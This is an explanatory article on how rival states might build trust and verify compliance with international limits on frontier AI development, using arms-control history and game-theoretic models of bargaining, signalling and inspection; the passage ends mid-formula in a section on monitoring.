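# Trust-building and verification in negotiations over limits on AI development

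## What an agreement on AI limits involves and how parties may rank the outcomes

In an international agreement on AI limits, states commit to restricting some part of the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI), especially the most capable, or "frontier", systems. Supporters fear that developers could lose control of a sufficiently capable system, or that a race to build one first could lead to war. Researchers usually discuss an agreement between the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models. As in nuclear arms control, where much of the vocabulary comes from, each state has to believe that the other will comply before it restrains itself.

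Suppose two rival states are discussing a cap on frontier AI, and one announces that it will not admit foreign inspectors, or that it will not accept any cap at all. Diplomats may respond with smaller steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, hoping that these will make agreement possible later. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the refusing state wants and fears.

### What an agreement could limit

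The most tangible thing to limit is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. An agreement could forbid any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on three claims that one government might need to check about another: that its AI chips are where it says they are, that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run, and that the model it submits for testing is the genuine one. States could also limit deployment, allowing a model to exist but restricting its use.

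Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a training run within a compute cap could still produce what the cap's designers wanted to prevent, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft agreement that adds research restrictions to chip controls. Developers could keep serving existing models but would have to stop research into frontier capabilities. Daley's own proposal is weaker than any of these. Both sides would declare their large training runs and accept some monitoring, which would give them warning while letting them keep developing and give up very little.

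Under any real limit, each side has reason to fear a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits that aims at a decisive lead. The response window is the time a party has to act on a violation before it becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario where the leading state is six months ahead and halts while its rival continues. The rival takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because much of its progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are illustrative, not estimates of any country's position. The weaker state also fears that a leader that only pretends to pause will move permanently out of reach.

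### Confidence-building, monitoring and verification

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a data exchange, that reduces fear or misreading without limiting anything. The standard example dates from 20 June 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. Kennedy (1963) called it "limited but practical" and hoped that wider measures would follow. The hotline did not require either side to give up a weapon, and it did not settle their dispute over inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests. Earlier that year, Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington had wanted seven, Daley recounts, and the treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

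The AI counterpart is a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed to establish it after a September 2026 summit, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Papers on AI governance define "confidence-building measures" more or less broadly. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) counts the 1990 Vienna Document, which provided for on-site inspections, among such measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) holds that they are not meant to be verifiable. This second, narrower sense is the better one for asking whether confidence-building measures can replace inspections, because the broader sense already includes inspections.

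Monitoring is the collection of information about whether a party keeps to agreed limits. States do some of it with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and which don't require access from the other side. On-site inspection is monitoring by people whom the inspected party lets into its facilities. Verification is monitoring plus judging from the findings whether a party complies. That judgement is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

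A dispute over a Soviet radar shows the two stages. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how US monitoring detected the construction of a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the early 1980s. The United States then judged that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and even offered its own definition of the country's "periphery", before eventually admitting the violation. The radar had little military value, but the United States pursued the matter because it cast doubt on Soviet compliance elsewhere. The accusation was also useful in domestic politics, because the Reagan administration was defending a missile-defence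 plan that the treaty did not allow.

With AI, monitoring might mean counting the chips in a data centre and recording how they are used. Verification would mean concluding that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for anyone to have carried out a forbidden training run.

### Four outcomes and how a state may rank them

Reduce each state's choice to restraining its frontier programme or advancing it, and there are four outcomes. Gan gives them illustrative values, here with the first state's payoff before the second's:

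| | Second state restrains itself | Second state advances |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains itself | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| First state advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each figure is the value of the outcome to a state if it survives, multiplied by its chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, minus the cost of advancing or pausing. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both states pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the states split equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each state gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

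Write R for restraint and A for advance, with the state's own choice first. The table then has the ordering of a prisoner's dilemma:

AR > RR > AA > RA

Both states gain from mutual restraint, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing raises a state's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if the other holds back, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if the other advances. Without a way to detect and respond to a secret advance, both states race and each ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get under mutual restraint.

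In an assurance game the first two terms change places:

RR > AR > AA > RA

A state with this ranking prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including winning the race, but will restrain itself only if it expects the other state to do the same. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes this situation by its older name, the stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all hold their places and catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others is better off chasing a rabbit. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has this form because superintelligence itself is so dangerous. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither state can improve its position by changing only its own choice.

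This view is closer to Gan's than it looks, because changing one belief about risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that one state racing alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two, so that the risk is 40 percent rather than 20. Gan's formulas then put advancing alone at 2.2 and waiting while the rival advances at 0.4. Mutual restraint stays at 2.5 and is now the best outcome.

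Deadlock requires only that a party rank mutual competition above mutual restraint, AA > RR. A typical full ordering is:

AR > AA > RR > RA

Oye stresses that one such party is enough for deadlock, since cooperation then offers no mutual benefit. Gan's formulas cannot produce this case, because they give each state the same share of control in a race as in a pause. But suppose a state expects nine tenths of the control from a race and puts the danger of racing at 20 percent. By the same arithmetic, a mutual race is worth 2.88 to that state and restraint is worth 2.5. Deadlock here results from the state's confidence of winning combined with its low estimate of the danger.

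Two rivals may rank the outcomes differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, and varies how bad each thinks losing control of superintelligence would be, relative to the benefit of winning safely. If both think it bad enough, both pause without needing a promise from the other. If they fear it less than the rival's first-mover advantage, a race is the only stable outcome, which is most likely when the two are nearly level. Between these extremes, some cases are a game of trust, and in others the leader prefers to pause while the laggard takes the chance to race. The paper cites open letters, expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control is growing, but these fall short of showing that governments have changed their rankings, which are the ones that matter in the model.

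### What "conflict" refers to

In the table, the alternative to agreement is an unrestrained race. Writers on the subject also use "conflict" to mean sanctions, including export controls on advanced chips, and war. A government may prefer a race to every limit on offer but prefer most of those limits to war.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways an arms race can lead to war. The race can become so expensive and threatening that fighting looks like a way to end the burden, or a state may launch a preventive war, attacking a rival that is close to taking the lead in order to stop the shift in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Gan's catastrophe figures cover AI failures and loss of control but not war. If the confident state in the deadlock example came to believe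 that war would be as ruinous as an AI catastrophe, and that it raised the total risk of racing from 20 to 30 percent, the value of a mutual race to that state would fall to 2.42. It would then no longer be in deadlock. A state's preference for a race therefore depends partly on its belief that the race will not lead to war.

### Refusing the monitoring and refusing the deal

A party may want mutual restraint and still reject monitoring, because access that shows compliance can also expose military or commercial secrets. This problem is known as the transparency–security trade-off. In Daley's AI example, an inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below its threshold may also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which facilities serve national security. Refusing monitoring on these grounds is not evidence that a state plans to cheat, although a state that did plan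 to cheat would give the same reason. Often the parties accept some monitoring but disagree about how much, as in the dispute over three inspections or seven. They can address the problem with checks that reveal less, or with limits that the other side can check from outside.

A party in deadlock over a mutual pause gains nothing from better monitoring, which would only assure it of an outcome it does not want. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to take part. Only different terms or different stakes can help in such cases. A state that would rather race than pause might still accept a high cap or a duty to declare large runs. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both parties prefer to conflict. If a state prefers a race to every possible deal, the range is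 empty for as long as a race is the alternative. Sometimes the obstacle is a sacred value, which its holder refuses to trade for any amount of material benefit. Adding money or a threat to a deal can then reduce support for it, which is called a backfire effect.

A state with assurance-game preferences wants mutual restraint most, but if it expects its rival to cheat, it will advance and turn down proposals for restraint, just as a state with deadlock preferences would. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Beijing naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". If Sullivan is right, reassurance could help, particularly a costly signal, which is an act that a trustworthy party would be willing to take and an untrustworthy one would not. But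 this is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, and other evidence fits a different one. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A state might object in this way because it mistrusts the proposer, or because it would rather race than stay behind under any terms.

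Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. In AI negotiations, this advice guards against the wishful thinking that leads negotiators to mistake a deadlocked rival for a frightened one and make concessions that gain them nothing. But negotiators who follow it too readily may decide that a frightened rival is deadlocked and walk away from an available deal.

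No single kind of evidence is enough to tell these cases apart. Formal models show what follows from a given ranking, but researchers have to assume the ranking. In experiments, researchers can measure the effect of changing one signal or inspection rule, but the participants do not govern states. The arms-control record covers real governments with much at stake, though cause and effect are hard to separate. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think US–Soviet relations changed first and that the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 were a result. Engineering tests can establish what a monitoring device detects and what information it leaks, but not whether a government would allow it. Current talks provide the most direct evidence about the parties, but negotiators have reasons to overstate both their fears and their willingness to walk away.

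## Game-theoretic models of trust, signals and refusal

### The bargaining range

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this observation into a model of when two rivals can both gain from a settlement. States A and B dispute something divisible, such as territory, that is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. A can expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share lies between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

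Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A accepts any share above 0.5, and B accepts any division that leaves A with less than 0.7, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. This range is 0.2 wide, which is the sum of the two costs.

Fearon concludes that scholars are wrong to assume rational states can be in deadlock over war, but the proof requires both sides' costs of fighting to be positive. This excludes states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". If B instead gains 0.15 from fighting, B's minimum demand rises to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, while A's stays at 0.5. The two demands sum to 1.05, more than there is to divide, so no deal exists even though neither side has misread the other.

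Few governments profit from war itself, but an AI race produces commercial models, tax revenue and military systems, and a government may expect these to outweigh its drawbacks. Fearon's reasons for doubting that deadlock occurs are therefore weaker for an AI race than for a war.

Even so, a state in deadlock over one deal may accept another. The confident state in the earlier example, which expected nine tenths of the control from a race, valued racing at 2.88 and an equal pause at 2.5. By Gan's formulas, it would prefer a pause to racing if the pause gave it more than about 61 percent of the control. A rival that agreed about the odds and the danger would value racing at only 0.32, and a pause at 0.7 even if the pause left it with no control. Both states would therefore gain from any pause that gave the confident state more than about 61 percent. But if the rival is just as confident of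 winning, each would need more than about 61 percent, so no division of control would satisfy both.

### Obstacles to a deal that both would prefer

If two states each expect to win nine tenths of the control, at least one is wrong. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same evidence would agree on each side's odds of winning, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. The states could find a deal by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide it to keep a military advantage.

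Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be stronger than Russia thought, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it. A government with a secret lead in AI would face a similar choice. Showing its unreleased models to a rival might win it a better deal, but might also help the rival catch up.

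Some models of technology races focus on what rivals know about each other's capability. Emery-Xu and co-authors (2024), whose work Gan describes, model how much safety countries choose under different assumptions about this knowledge, and how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. Better information could help by correcting the overconfidence that eliminated the bargaining range above, or harm by showing two rivals that they are nearly level, which is when Roussel and colleagues find a race most likely. Gan's own model takes each country's payoffs as given, so it doesn't cover a government that is unsure whether its rival is frightened or in deadlock.

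States also hide how much a conflict would hurt them. Suppose A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, knowing only that conflict would cost B either 0.1 or 0.35, with equal probability. A can safely demand just under 0.7. If A demands just under 0.95, B accepts only if its cost is 0.35; otherwise the two fight and A gets 0.5. The larger demand is worth about 0.725 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of conflict. B could announce its cost first, but it would claim 0.1 either way, so A would learn nothing.

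Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees a related incentive in talks between nuclear powers. If officials seem eager for an agreement, the other side may demand political concessions for it. A government that wants a limit may therefore pretend otherwise to get better terms, which makes deadlock harder for outsiders to recognise.

A commitment problem can prevent a deal even between states that know everything about each other. It arises when one of them would later have an incentive to break the bargain. Suppose that A is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to modest demands in the future. Fearon shows that B does better to attack now if

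δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight B gives to each period relative to the one before. Let δ be 0.9, and let B's loss from war equal the value of holding the whole prize for one period, so that b = 1. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.7, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. Even if A gave up everything in the current period, B would lose more from the worse terms it would have to accept in all later periods.

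A first-mover advantage creates a similar problem. In the single dispute where each side's cost is 0.1, suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if it struck second. A would refrain from attacking only if its share were at least 0.65, but B would refrain only if A's share were at most 0.55. Both would prefer a settlement at 0.6 to an open war, yet each would be tempted to break it. An AI breakout could be tempting for the same reason.

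Reassurance about motives does not solve these problems, because the states in Fearon's examples already understand each other's motives perfectly. The remedy is to change what each state could gain by breaking its word. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from limiting the sources of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. A limit on compute could serve this purpose if the rival could verify it.

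Fearon is less convinced that indivisible stakes prevent agreement. States can usually add money to a deal or link it to other issues, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. When leaders cannot divide something, the reason is usually domestic politics. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the candidates alternate. Control of the first superintelligence may look just as hard to divide, although states could in principle own it jointly or give each other a veto over its use. Negotiators would still have to devise such an arrangement, though trust may make it easier to accept.

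### Mistrust between parties that want restraint

Trust-building has most to offer when the obstacle is doubt about motives. The models in this field involve three kinds of party, here with illustrative payoffs:

| | Mutual restraint | Exploiting the other | Mutual advance | Being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating party | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Party tempted to cheat | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock party | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

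The reciprocating party has the preferences of an assurance game, and the party tempted to cheat has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability that the other side restrains itself. The reciprocating party's expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from advancing. Restraint is better only if q exceeds 2/3. Two reciprocating parties that each estimate q at 60 percent will therefore both advance, although each would most prefer mutual restraint.

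In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three sources of conflict. Mistrust is a side's uncertainty about its rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is its faulty view of what the rival has done, and misunderstanding is its uncertainty about what the rival has perceived or how far the rival trusts it. When the game repeats, a single misperceived act can set off a long conflict. Cooperation eventually returns if both sides know about the misperception, but the conflict can become permanent if the side that acted doesn't know how the other saw its act.

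This is a good theoretical argument for a hotline or an AI incident channel, through which one government can learn that the other has mistaken an accident for an attack. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that tragic spirals between states that only want security should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in repeated dealings such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the chance of a misperception approaches zero.

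### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd theorizes that mistrustful states can reassure each other through costly signals. These signals work if trustworthy parties will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose that before the main decision one party can make a gesture that lowers its own payoff, such as delaying a large training run. The receiver is a reciprocating party, which will restrain itself if the gesture convinces it and will otherwise advance. For a reciprocating sender, a successful gesture turns mutual advance into mutual restraint and raises its payoff from 2 to 4, so it will give up as much as 2 to make the gesture. A deadlock sender would use the gesture to lure the receiver into restraint and then advance anyway, which raises its payoff from 3 to 4, so it will give up less than 1.

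Either sender would make a gesture that lowers its payoff by less than 1, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Neither would make one that lowers its payoff by more than 2. Only the reciprocating sender would accept a loss between 1 and 2, so a receiver who sees the sender accept a loss of 1.5 can safely restrain itself in return.

The signal reveals a deadlock party but does not change its preferences. A deadlock party that declines to make the gesture still gets 3 from mutual advance and would get 2 from mutual restraint. The receiver learns that further reassurance is pointless and that it should offer different terms or prepare for a race. A gesture that requires a fixed sacrifice also fails to expose a party tempted to cheat. That party would raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by luring the receiver into restraint, so it will sacrifice as much as a reciprocating party.

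Kydd's fuller model avoids this difficulty because a player who makes the gesture gives up a chance to exploit the other side. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version in which the first round's stakes are a fraction α of the second's. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and a hostile player's payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if neither player cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. The hostile player is a party tempted to cheat, and the model contains no deadlock party.

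Let t be each player's initial belief that the other is benign. A hostile player that cooperates in the first round gives up α, whatever the other does, but can expect to gain 2t in the second round by exploiting a benign partner it has deceived. It will therefore not attempt the deception if α is greater than 2t. A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if not, for an expected loss of α(1 − 2t) when t is below one half, but it can expect 2t from cooperation in the second round. First-round cooperation therefore separates the two kinds of player when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

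If each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the first round must carry between 40 and 67 percent of the stakes of the second. If they think the chance is 10 percent, the range is 20 to 25 percent. This supports Kydd's claim that a suitable first step exists whenever the players have some trust in each other, however little. But the range shrinks as trust falls, so the most suspicious rivals have to judge the size of the first step most precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, intermediate stakes did work best, but players cooperated less than the model predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation harder.

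If the model applies to AI, a state would show more convincingly that it is not trying to win the race by halting its largest training run than by publishing a safety method or hosting a conference. A state bent on winning could publish the method or host the conference without losing much of its lead, but it would give up far more by halting the run than a state that did not aim to win.

### When talk alone can help

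Making a statement requires no sacrifice, and statements have no effect in Fearon's bargaining model. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which talk alone can almost eliminate the chance of an arms race that would otherwise be certain.

In their model, two states simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. A state that arms pays a cost that only it knows. If it arms alone, it also gains μ, and if it stays unarmed while the other arms, it loses d. A state whose cost is below μ arms regardless of what the other does. A state with a cost of μ or more prefers to do the same as the other.

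Even if only a small share of states would arm whatever the others do, that can be enough to make every state arm. Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 percent of possible states would arm regardless. But a state that allows for a 1.25 percent chance of facing one of them will arm if its own cost is below about 0.22, which brings the share to 2.8 percent. This gives states with slightly higher costs a reason to arm too, and the share climbs to 4.7 percent, then 7.1, and eventually 100. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every state ends up arming whenever F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or less. The condition requires states with low costs to be common enough to frighten those with higher costs.

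Now suppose each state first sends a friendly or a hostile message. Every state wants the other to stay unarmed, but in one equilibrium not all of them send the friendly message. States with the highest costs of arming, by far the largest group, send it sincerely. The few with the lowest costs also send it, and then arm. Those with somewhat higher costs send the hostile message, because they most want to match the other state's choice and a hostile message removes the uncertainty about what that choice will be. If both states send hostile messages, neither arms, since each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. If only one does, both arm. If both messages are friendly, the peaceful states stay unarmed, because the states most likely to spread the contagion have already identified themselves.

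As μ falls towards zero and the determined states become very rare, the probability of an arms race in this equilibrium approaches zero. The result holds only if costs are independent and the temptation to arm alone is small, and it does not extend to cases where moving first brings a large advantage. Every state in the model also prefers mutual restraint to an arms race, so none is in deadlock. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and even in the favourable one a sincere state occasionally trusts an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British and which Hitler signed without intending to keep it.

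For AI talks, the result supports diplomacy between governments that both fear a race, but it gives no reason to expect that talking will sway a government that is confident of winning the race.

### Osgood's graduated steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for rivals too suspicious to sign anything. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, usually shortened to GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries out each on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return. It invites the rival to respond with steps of its own choosing, and it keeps enough force to defend itself throughout. If the rival reciprocates, the steps grow larger. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator retaliates in proportion and then resumes its conciliatory steps.

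GRIT predates Kydd's model, but the same arithmetic shows when it should work. A single step that lowers a party's payoff by 0.5 is weak evidence that the party will reciprocate, because a deadlock party would accept that loss to lure its rival into restraint. Three such steps lower the payoff by 1.5. A deadlock party that knows its rival will hold back until the third step has no reason to begin, while a reciprocating party would still find all three worthwhile. The receiver should therefore answer the early steps with small ones and save any major restraint until the sender's total loss is large enough to be convincing.

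GRIT suits a rival that refuses inspections, because neither side needs the other's permission to act. But each side must be able to see the other's steps from outside. A government can publicly withdraw a model from use, but a halt to secret research has no value as a signal unless someone can confirm it. Kydd relates the theory of reassurance to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, and psychologists have tested GRIT itself in laboratory games. A true deadlock party will not reciprocate GRIT's concessions, although their small size limits the damage.

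### Remedies for deadlock

The deadlock party in the table gets 3 from mutual advance and 2 from mutual restraint, so a remedy has to close a gap of 1. The most direct remedy is a side payment. If the two sides' payoffs are in the same units and one can transfer value to the other, a reciprocating party could pay the deadlock party 1.5 and still come out ahead, because it gains 2 when mutual restraint replaces mutual advance. The deadlock party would then get 3.5 from the deal, compared with 3 from mutual advance.

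But the deadlock party could get 4 by cheating, even if it lost the payment. The payment has made it want the deal but also tempted it to cheat. To make compliance more attractive than cheating, the payment would have to exceed 2, which is more than the deal is worth to the payer. The temptation would be greater still if the deadlock party could cheat undetected and keep the payment. The payer therefore needs monitoring. If the deadlock party refuses both the deal and monitoring, paying it to accept only the deal is not enough.

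The form of payment also matters. States used to buy off disputes with cash, and Fearon mentions that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Today a state might offer access to advanced AI chips, but these would strengthen the recipient in any later race and so recreate the commitment problem of a rising power. If the issue involves a sacred value, offering payment may backfire.

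Issue linkage compensates one side for concessions on AI with concessions on another issue, one that matters more to it than to its rival. This makes more deals possible, but it also means that disputes over other issues can block each deal. Weisiger describes this problem in nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia. American officials would not want to secure an agreement by improving Russia's chances in Ukraine, while Russian officials may want to withhold arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on the war. Weisiger also expects a significant faction in Congress to oppose any agreement on the grounds that its concessions were not worth making.

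Making conflict worse for the deadlock party can have the same effect as making agreement better. If a threat of sanctions lowers the party's payoff for mutual advance from 3 to 1.5, it will prefer mutual restraint to mutual advance. As with a payment, the party can still be tempted to cheat.

One objection to making threats is that a threat looks like proof of hostile intent. If the target is frightened but would reciprocate restraint, the threat may persuade it that the other side will never restrain itself. During the Cold War, people who blamed mutual fear for the danger of war wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while people who blamed Soviet aggression wanted the United States to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström point out that their model cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that mistrust is the problem.

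The objection is sound but can be overstated, because the same threat also gives a frightened party more reason to avoid a race. If the threat reduces the reciprocating party's payoff for mutual advance by 1.5, that party will restrain itself if it sees at least a 1/3 chance that the other side will do so, down from 2/3 without the threat. It therefore still chooses restraint if the threat lowers its trust from 70 to 40 percent, but if its trust falls to 30 percent, it advances and the threat has backfired. This assumes that the penalty applies only if both sides advance. Sanctions that stay in place whatever the target does leave the threshold at 2/3 and can still destroy trust. A government that threatens a rival whose motives it doesn't know should therefore specify what conduct would end the penalty, and make its promise to end it as believable as the threat. The threat is still risky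 because, as Fearon argues, the actions that make a threat convincing often make war more likely.

Evidence of a shared danger avoids part of this problem. If both governments learn that advanced models are harder to control than they thought, each has less to gain from racing, and neither has threatened the other. Weisiger credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with making the threat of nuclear war feel real, but doubts that another crisis would reliably help. A crisis over Ukraine might instead convince Russian leaders that brinkmanship works. It is also unclear whether close calls such as Able Archer, a 1983 military exercise that one side could have mistaken for preparation for an attack, made governments more open to arms control.

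Smaller limits, such as a high cap or a ban on one dangerous use of AI, leave the deadlock party more of what it hopes to gain from racing, but a limit loose enough to be acceptable may not prevent much. An expiry date makes a stricter limit easier to accept, because a government that later regrets the deal has a lawful way out. However, it also gives both sides a reason to prepare for the race to resume, and a side that expects to be weaker by then may prefer to race immediately.

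The last option is to wait. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, a state's willingness to arm depends partly on its leader's beliefs and priorities, so a deadlock may end when a new leader takes office or the current one gets new information. But waiting can also make agreement harder. Weisiger expects that the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it will be to revive the fear that drove Cold War negotiators, and years of AI progress without a disaster could have a similar effect. Shifts in the balance of power may also create new commitment problems. Governments in deadlock over limits still have reason to keep a hotline open while they wait, because a government that wants to win a race can still want to avoid an accidental war.

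## Game-theoretic models of monitoring

### The inspection game

Monitoring can restrain even a rival with bad intentions if it makes cheating unprofitable, whereas reassurance depends on what the rival wants. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the standard model, the inspection game. In this model, an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to a rule, such as a treaty limit. That party may have an incentive to break the rule and plans any violation strategically.

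*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for not having one is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.50. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would buy tickets, and the operator could save money by stopping the checks. Passengers would then stop buying tickets, and checking would become worthwhile again. Neither constant inspection nor constant compliance is stable, so both sides act at random. Inspectors check 5 percent of passengers, because at that rate the average fine for travelling without a ticket equals the €3 ticket price. Passengers travel without a ticket 2.5 percent of the time, because at that rate the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

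Suppose that inspectors fail to recognise a third of invalid tickets. They then have to check 7.5 percent of passengers to have the same effect, and passengers cheat 3.75 percent of the time. Inspectors who are better at spotting cheats can therefore check less often and still face less cheating. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds the same paradox in arms control, where countries use a verification technology less often the better it is. A small number of inspections therefore does not prove that a system is weak.

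An arms inspector's main aim is to prevent violations, so Avenhaus leaves out the cost of checking when he turns to treaties. A state gets 0 if it complies, gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if the inspector catches it. It will comply if the chance of detection is greater than

d / (b + d)

If the gain from a violation equals the penalty for being caught, the inspector needs more than a 50 percent chance of catching the violation to deter it. A penalty three times as large as the gain lowers the threshold to 25 percent, while a gain three times as large as the penalty raises it to 75 percent. An AI breakout could be hard to deter because a decisive lead would be worth a great deal and would make the winner hard to punish.

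The threshold applies only if inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If false alarms occur and hurt both sides, an inspector who is sure that a state is complying expects further checks to produce only false alarms, and would rather stop. The state would then start to cheat, and the cycle from the Munich trains would return. Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit publicly to a procedure, including its rate of false alarms, before the state decides whether to cheat. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule could provide this commitment, because it would oblige inspectors to keep checking even when they expect to find nothing.

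*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* models evidence as a matter of degree rather than as either "detected" or "not detected". A gap in a data centre's records would be ambiguous evidence, since careless record-keeping could cause it as easily as a secret training run.

### Timely detection

Even certain detection fails to deter if it comes too late. Avenhaus considers a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of each year exposes any violation, but where the violator gains more the longer the violation has lasted. Suppose the gain grows at a constant rate to 3 over a full year, and the penalty is 1. A state that starts cheating in January, knowing that inspectors will catch it in December, still gains 2 overall. If they caught it after four months, it would gain nothing, and after two months it would lose 0.5.

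Extra inspections during the year shorten the time that a violation can last. With one such inspection and no false alarms, the penalty must be at least half the value of a full year's cheating to deter a violation. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty must be at least two thirds of that value. *Timely inspection and deterrence* examines agreements with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. In an AI agreement, the response window is the critical time.

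### When openness is dangerous

In all these games, the inspectors already have access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the decision to grant it. The model has a host, which could build new weapons, and a monitor, which fears them. The monitor can respond to the threat with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, or it can reward the host for not arming. If the host chooses to allow monitoring, the monitor is more likely to notice an attempt to arm, but may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

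One part of the model gives the least transparency that assures compliance. Let τ be the chance that the monitor notices an attempt to arm in a given period. The host complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

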